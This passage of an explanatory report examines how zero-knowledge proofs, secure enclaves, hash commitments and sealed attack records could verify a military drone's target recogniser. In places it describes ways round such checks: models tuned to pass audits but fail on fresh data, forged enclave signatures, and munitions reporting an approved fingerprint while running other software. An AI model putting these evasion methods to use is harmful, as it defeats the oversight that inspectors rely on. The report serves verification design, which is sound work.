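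*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to whole evaluations. The software proves the model's answer to each test item and ties it to a hash of the model. If the ministry published those proofs together, everyone could see which images fooled the recogniser. The munition would need a further proof, also described in the paper, that checks all the others and releases only the final score. Even then, the proofs reveal the model's general architecture, so an enemy could train a similar recogniser to practise on, though without the ministry's data it might have different weaknesses.

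The same mathematics can prove more than a pass mark. In a method from Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the developer commits to the training data, proves that the finished model was trained on it, and then answers agreed questions about both. In one of their audits, the developer proves that no training image is too similar to a copyright holder's picture. A ministry could use that check to show that its developers had not trained on the keeper's images or near copies of them. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes a proof that a model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy on reference data. That would have caught the Air Force recogniser that was about 90% confident and perhaps 25% right, provided the reference data included missiles seen from above.

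### Running the test in an enclave

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs code in isolation. When the enclave starts, the chip measures the software loaded into it and signs the measurement with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer, a process called attestation. The computer's owner can switch the machine off but is not supposed to be able to read or alter what happens inside the enclave.

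*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a test system built on this principle. The auditor sends encrypted test data and test code to the enclave, and the developer sends an encrypted model. Neither sees the other's files. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the fingerprints of the model, the code and the data to the score.

For the munition, an enclave has one clear advantage over a zero-knowledge proof. It hides the test images from the ministry, so the keeper could reuse at least some of them. A ministry that computes its own proof has to have the images, so the keeper cannot safely use them again. At 500 tractors per season, the collection would then last eight tests, which might be less than a year of updates in wartime.

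*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits when people want to trust only cryptography, and enclaves when they are willing to trust the hardware. An alliance that tests every monthly update might choose an enclave, while two rivals that inspect each other once a year would probably prefer a proof.

### What researchers have built, and what it costs

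Proving a calculation takes far longer than doing it, but checking the proof is quick. South and colleagues needed 3.1 seconds per image to prove the output of a small classifier with about 20,000 internal numbers, or parameters. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, proving each piece of text took 2,781 seconds and required a 219-gigabyte key file, because the model does far more arithmetic per answer.

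Newer systems handle much larger models. The earlier zkLLM system took 388 seconds to prove one run of a language model with 7 billion parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and 803 seconds for one with 13 billion, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) reported 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The two figures for 13-billion-parameter models are not strictly comparable, since *zkLLMPoT* is built for proofs about training, but proving is clearly getting faster.

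| Work | Model | Time or cost | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Image classifier, 20,000 parameters | 3.1 seconds per image | 0.03 seconds |
| South and colleagues | Language model, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per output | 2.7 seconds |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier | 48 to 328 seconds per image, for one training step | 0.01 seconds |
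| zkLLM | Language model, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds per run | 2.4 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Language models, 0.125 to 13 billion parameters | 16 to 131 seconds per 512-token text | Not stated |
| Schnabl and colleagues (enclave) | Language model, 8 billion parameters | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens | Not stated |

The MobileNet figures are the best guide to the munition because engineers designed that model for phones, which have limits similar to a drone's. At 48 to 328 seconds per image, 2,500 images would take one computer between about 33 hours and nine and a half days. Those times are for training steps, which involve more work than tests, so testing such a model should take less time, although a recogniser that searches whole video frames would need more arithmetic. The ministry could also split the work among several machines. For comparison, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the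 cost of their copyright audit at $108 for about a thousand images.

Much faster methods exist, but some would reveal too much. The system in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a run in 5.8 milliseconds, but its proofs include some of the model's parameters. That might be acceptable for a commercial chatbot but not for a secret weapon.

Enclaves are cheaper than most proofs but were slow in the first audits. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter model in an enclave at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. They put the cost at 21.7 times that of the graphics processor, but that figure is for an unprotected conventional processor. At their prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. They expected graphics processors with built-in protection to cut the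 overhead to perhaps five times. At the time, that protection did not extend across several processors, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which it does. The slowdown should not matter much to the munition's testers, because a recogniser small enough to fly can probably process 2,500 images in an enclave in minutes.

The computation required is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss these methods for small recognisers. But both approaches often use a rounded or compressed version of the model, so the ministry should make sure this is the version that runs on the munition's processor.

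### Trusting the hardware

Unlike an enclave, a zero-knowledge proof stays convincing even if the ministry owns every computer involved. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one widely used enclave design, lists what its users must trust, including the chipmaker, its firmware and whoever physically hosts the machine. In a ministry's own test centre, that host is the ministry itself, which is the party under suspicion.

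*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server can forge enclave signatures using equipment that costs less than $1,000. Intel and AMD do not promise that their enclaves will stop physical attacks, and *PAL\*M* (2026), a recent system for certifying properties of large models, also excludes such attacks from its guarantees. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proper fix needs new hardware, and machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack. That protection is less reassuring to a foreign government, which has to rely on the ministry's guards, than to a bank that rents a server from a cloud company.

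The two sides could put the machine in a neutral building and guard it together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a similar proposal for checking large training runs on a cluster that both parties trust. It describes the gap between commercial attestation and attestation that could resist a state with physical access as still substantial, but narrowing. The two sides would also argue about whose chips to use, since a Chinese inspector is unlikely to accept a signature that depends on an American company's key. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several makers' enclaves so that each party can choose which signature to trust. But a single broken enclave could then leak the recogniser or the test images.

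### What a valid proof misses

Luck and colleagues showed that a sound proof can have a worthless result. They built models that scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. This works only if the developer sees at least some of the audit data before committing to the model. Six of the nine published certification schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. Their remedy is to make the test data independent of the model and its training data, which is why the ministry has to commit to its recogniser before the random numbers pick any images.

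That does not protect against a bad collection of images. If all 4,000 winter tractors stood on cleared roads, the proof would be valid but reveal little about tractors in snowy fields. If the labellers had marked some tractors as tanks, the recogniser would get credit for attacking them. South and colleagues concede that their certificates are "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

The proof also starts from a stored image, so it cannot show that the munition's camera is in focus, that an operator's order to stop arrives in time, or that soldiers will obey a ban on search mode in snow. Live trials and inspections of the army's instructions would still have to cover those.

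### Who vouches for the images

The keeper answers the questions that cryptography leaves open. An office such as DOT&E could do this, or a team of engineers from allied countries. Either would need clearances, because the pictures of tanks might show which camouflage and decoys the army had tried. Either would also need to be independent of the programme, since the ministry could otherwise choose easy images and use the cryptography to certify the result.

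The keeper could publish a signed statement next to the collection's fingerprint. In it, the keeper might give the number of different tractors in each season, describe how widely the locations and conditions varied, and confirm that no developer had seen the pictures. A second team could check a random sample of the labels. If 2% of all the labels were wrong, a sample of 149 would have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong label.

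Outsiders would still have to trust the keeper that the images were suitable and the labels correct, but they would no longer have to believe anyone's report of the score. A dishonest keeper could also leak images to the developers, and no proof would reveal this directly.

A foreign government might reject any keeper that the ministry chose. It could supply some of the tractor pictures itself, because pictures of farm machinery are not secret. The ministry would commit to the recogniser first, then prove that it also met the mark on the foreign pictures. These pictures would have to resemble what the munition's cameras produce, so the ministry might have to reveal something about those cameras or fly them over tractors that the foreign government had chosen. As with the sealed computer, the ministry should allow very few such tests, because many would expose the recogniser's weaknesses.

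### The warhead test

Nuclear scientists have turned the marble game into a physical inspection of warheads. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes a method designed never to measure a warhead's secrets, whereas an information barrier measures them and then hides them.

An inspector has one warhead known to be genuine, perhaps taken from a deployed missile of the inspector's choice, and wants to know whether a second one is identical. A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead and leaves a pattern on a bank of detectors. The pattern would reveal the design, so the host secretly preloads each detector with enough counts to bring a genuine warhead's total to an agreed number, say 1,200. Where a genuine warhead would add 450 counts, the host preloads 750. If the second warhead is genuine, the inspector sees about 1,200 at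 every detector, which reveals nothing about the design because both sides could predict it. If a fake adds 600 counts at that point, the detector finishes at 1,350 instead of 1,200.

The host could try to preload one set of detectors to suit the fake, so the inspector decides at random which set goes with which warhead. The host then has an even chance of escaping detection in a single round, but Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 95% after five rounds.

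*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the method on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes. The matching pattern gave a flat result, as expected. Three of the four altered patterns stood out clearly, and the fourth, in which one aluminium cube replaced a steel one, was borderline. Reviewers at Sandia National Laboratories (2015), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that inspectors would have to keep track of the genuine warhead between visits, or the host might replace it.

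Two recognisers are easier to compare than two warheads, because identical files have identical fingerprints. But knowing which file a weapon will use is much harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that AI has no equivalent.

### Software that changes after inspection

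As with the sealed computer, an army could load a different recogniser after the inspection. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) identified a similar problem with a ban on autonomous weapons, which their group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, favours. They warn that if a semi-autonomous weapon can already find, track and prioritise targets by itself, making it fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch. A remotely controlled vehicle with good sensors and computers might need only new software to gain the same abilities. They consider it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option.

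Inspectors could reduce the problem by sampling. If 5% of the munitions in the army's depots carry an unapproved recogniser, checking 59 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The arithmetic is the same as for live trials, since the chance of finding none is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. If only 1% carried an unapproved recogniser, inspectors would need 299 checks for the same chance.

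The calculation assumes that each munition reports the fingerprint of the software it is running. A dishonest army could program munitions to report the approved fingerprint while running something else. An enclave in each munition could sign the report, but the army would have physical access, tools and plenty of time to tamper with it. It would be safer to let inspectors choose munitions at random and connect their memory chips to a jointly built reader that shows only "match" or "no match". This check would still miss a second recogniser on an undeclared chip.

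Some researchers want to build the checks into the processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes tamper-resistant devices that could verify which limits a drone's software contains. It calls this use speculative and says that preventing an army from replacing the chip during a conflict is "a very difficult problem". A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), says that a state could stop the verification at any moment. The arrangement might still last if both sides wanted it and each could stop its own verification if the other did.

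That seems about right for peacetime, but the arrangement would probably not survive the first month of a war, because enemy inspectors would lose access to the depots. Allies could do better, because they can keep inspecting each other. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport", a chain of commitments that follows each warhead through its life. A similar chain could link each version of the recogniser to the last, with a new proof for every update.

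Public fingerprints would also have some value against an enemy. If the ministry published a plain hash of the recogniser, anyone who recovered an unexploded munition and managed to extract the file could check it against the hash. A match would be strong evidence that the army was using the version it had tested. A mismatch would convince fewer people, because the finder could have substituted a different file.

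### Sealed records of attacks

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking after an attack whether a person ordered it, since nobody can prove that a weapon has no hidden autonomous mode. The operator's console would record what the operator saw, the orders given, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The state would keep this record, and a "glass box", a sealed device whose design everyone could inspect, would store only the time and a hash of the record.

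Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the hashes during visits. If an attack looked suspicious, they could ask for the record and check it against the hash, which would no longer match if anyone had altered even one bit. A second glass box on the weapon would record when it fired and whether it had received the console's code, and the records should show that the order came before the shot.

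This would suit a reusable drone better than the example munition, whose box would probably be destroyed in the explosion. The box on the console would survive, and in confirmation mode it should hold a sealed approval for every attack. An attack without one would suggest that the weapon was in search mode or that a record was missing. The UN panel that investigated the Kargu-2 in Libya had no such records.

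The hash shows that nobody changed the record later, but not that the record was true when the console made it. An army might feed the console old video, or launch munitions from an undeclared console. Investigators would also need to know that an attack had taken place. Even then, the state could claim to have lost the file, though that claim would be harder to make repeatedly.

Sealed records would also allow a check that South and colleagues designed for commercial models, in which a user challenges the developer to prove that the tested model produced a particular answer. After a strike on a tractor, investigators could ask the ministry to prove that the approved recogniser scored the recorded image above the threshold. If the ministry could not, either the image or the recogniser was not what the army had claimed. A successful proof would show that the approved recogniser was at fault,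 and the keeper could add the image to the next test.

### Whether any military has tried this

It is unclear whether any armed force has used these methods on an AI weapon. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme and the proposals for tamper-resistant chips are designs, not reports of trials, and a ministry that ran a trial might keep it secret.

Official work on warheads has gone further. Sandia National Laboratories' *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements* describes CONFIDANTE, a zero-knowledge system that lets inspectors take the measurement themselves in real time, without detectors that the host has loaded with secret information. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) reports successful tests with both matching and non-matching objects and sets out procedures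 meant to make such equipment acceptable in nuclear facilities.

A defence ministry and an ally could start with an unclassified vehicle recogniser, which is less sensitive than a weapon. A joint team could keep the test images while each country tried to verify the other's result. The trial would cost little and show whether their officials could agree on a pass mark.
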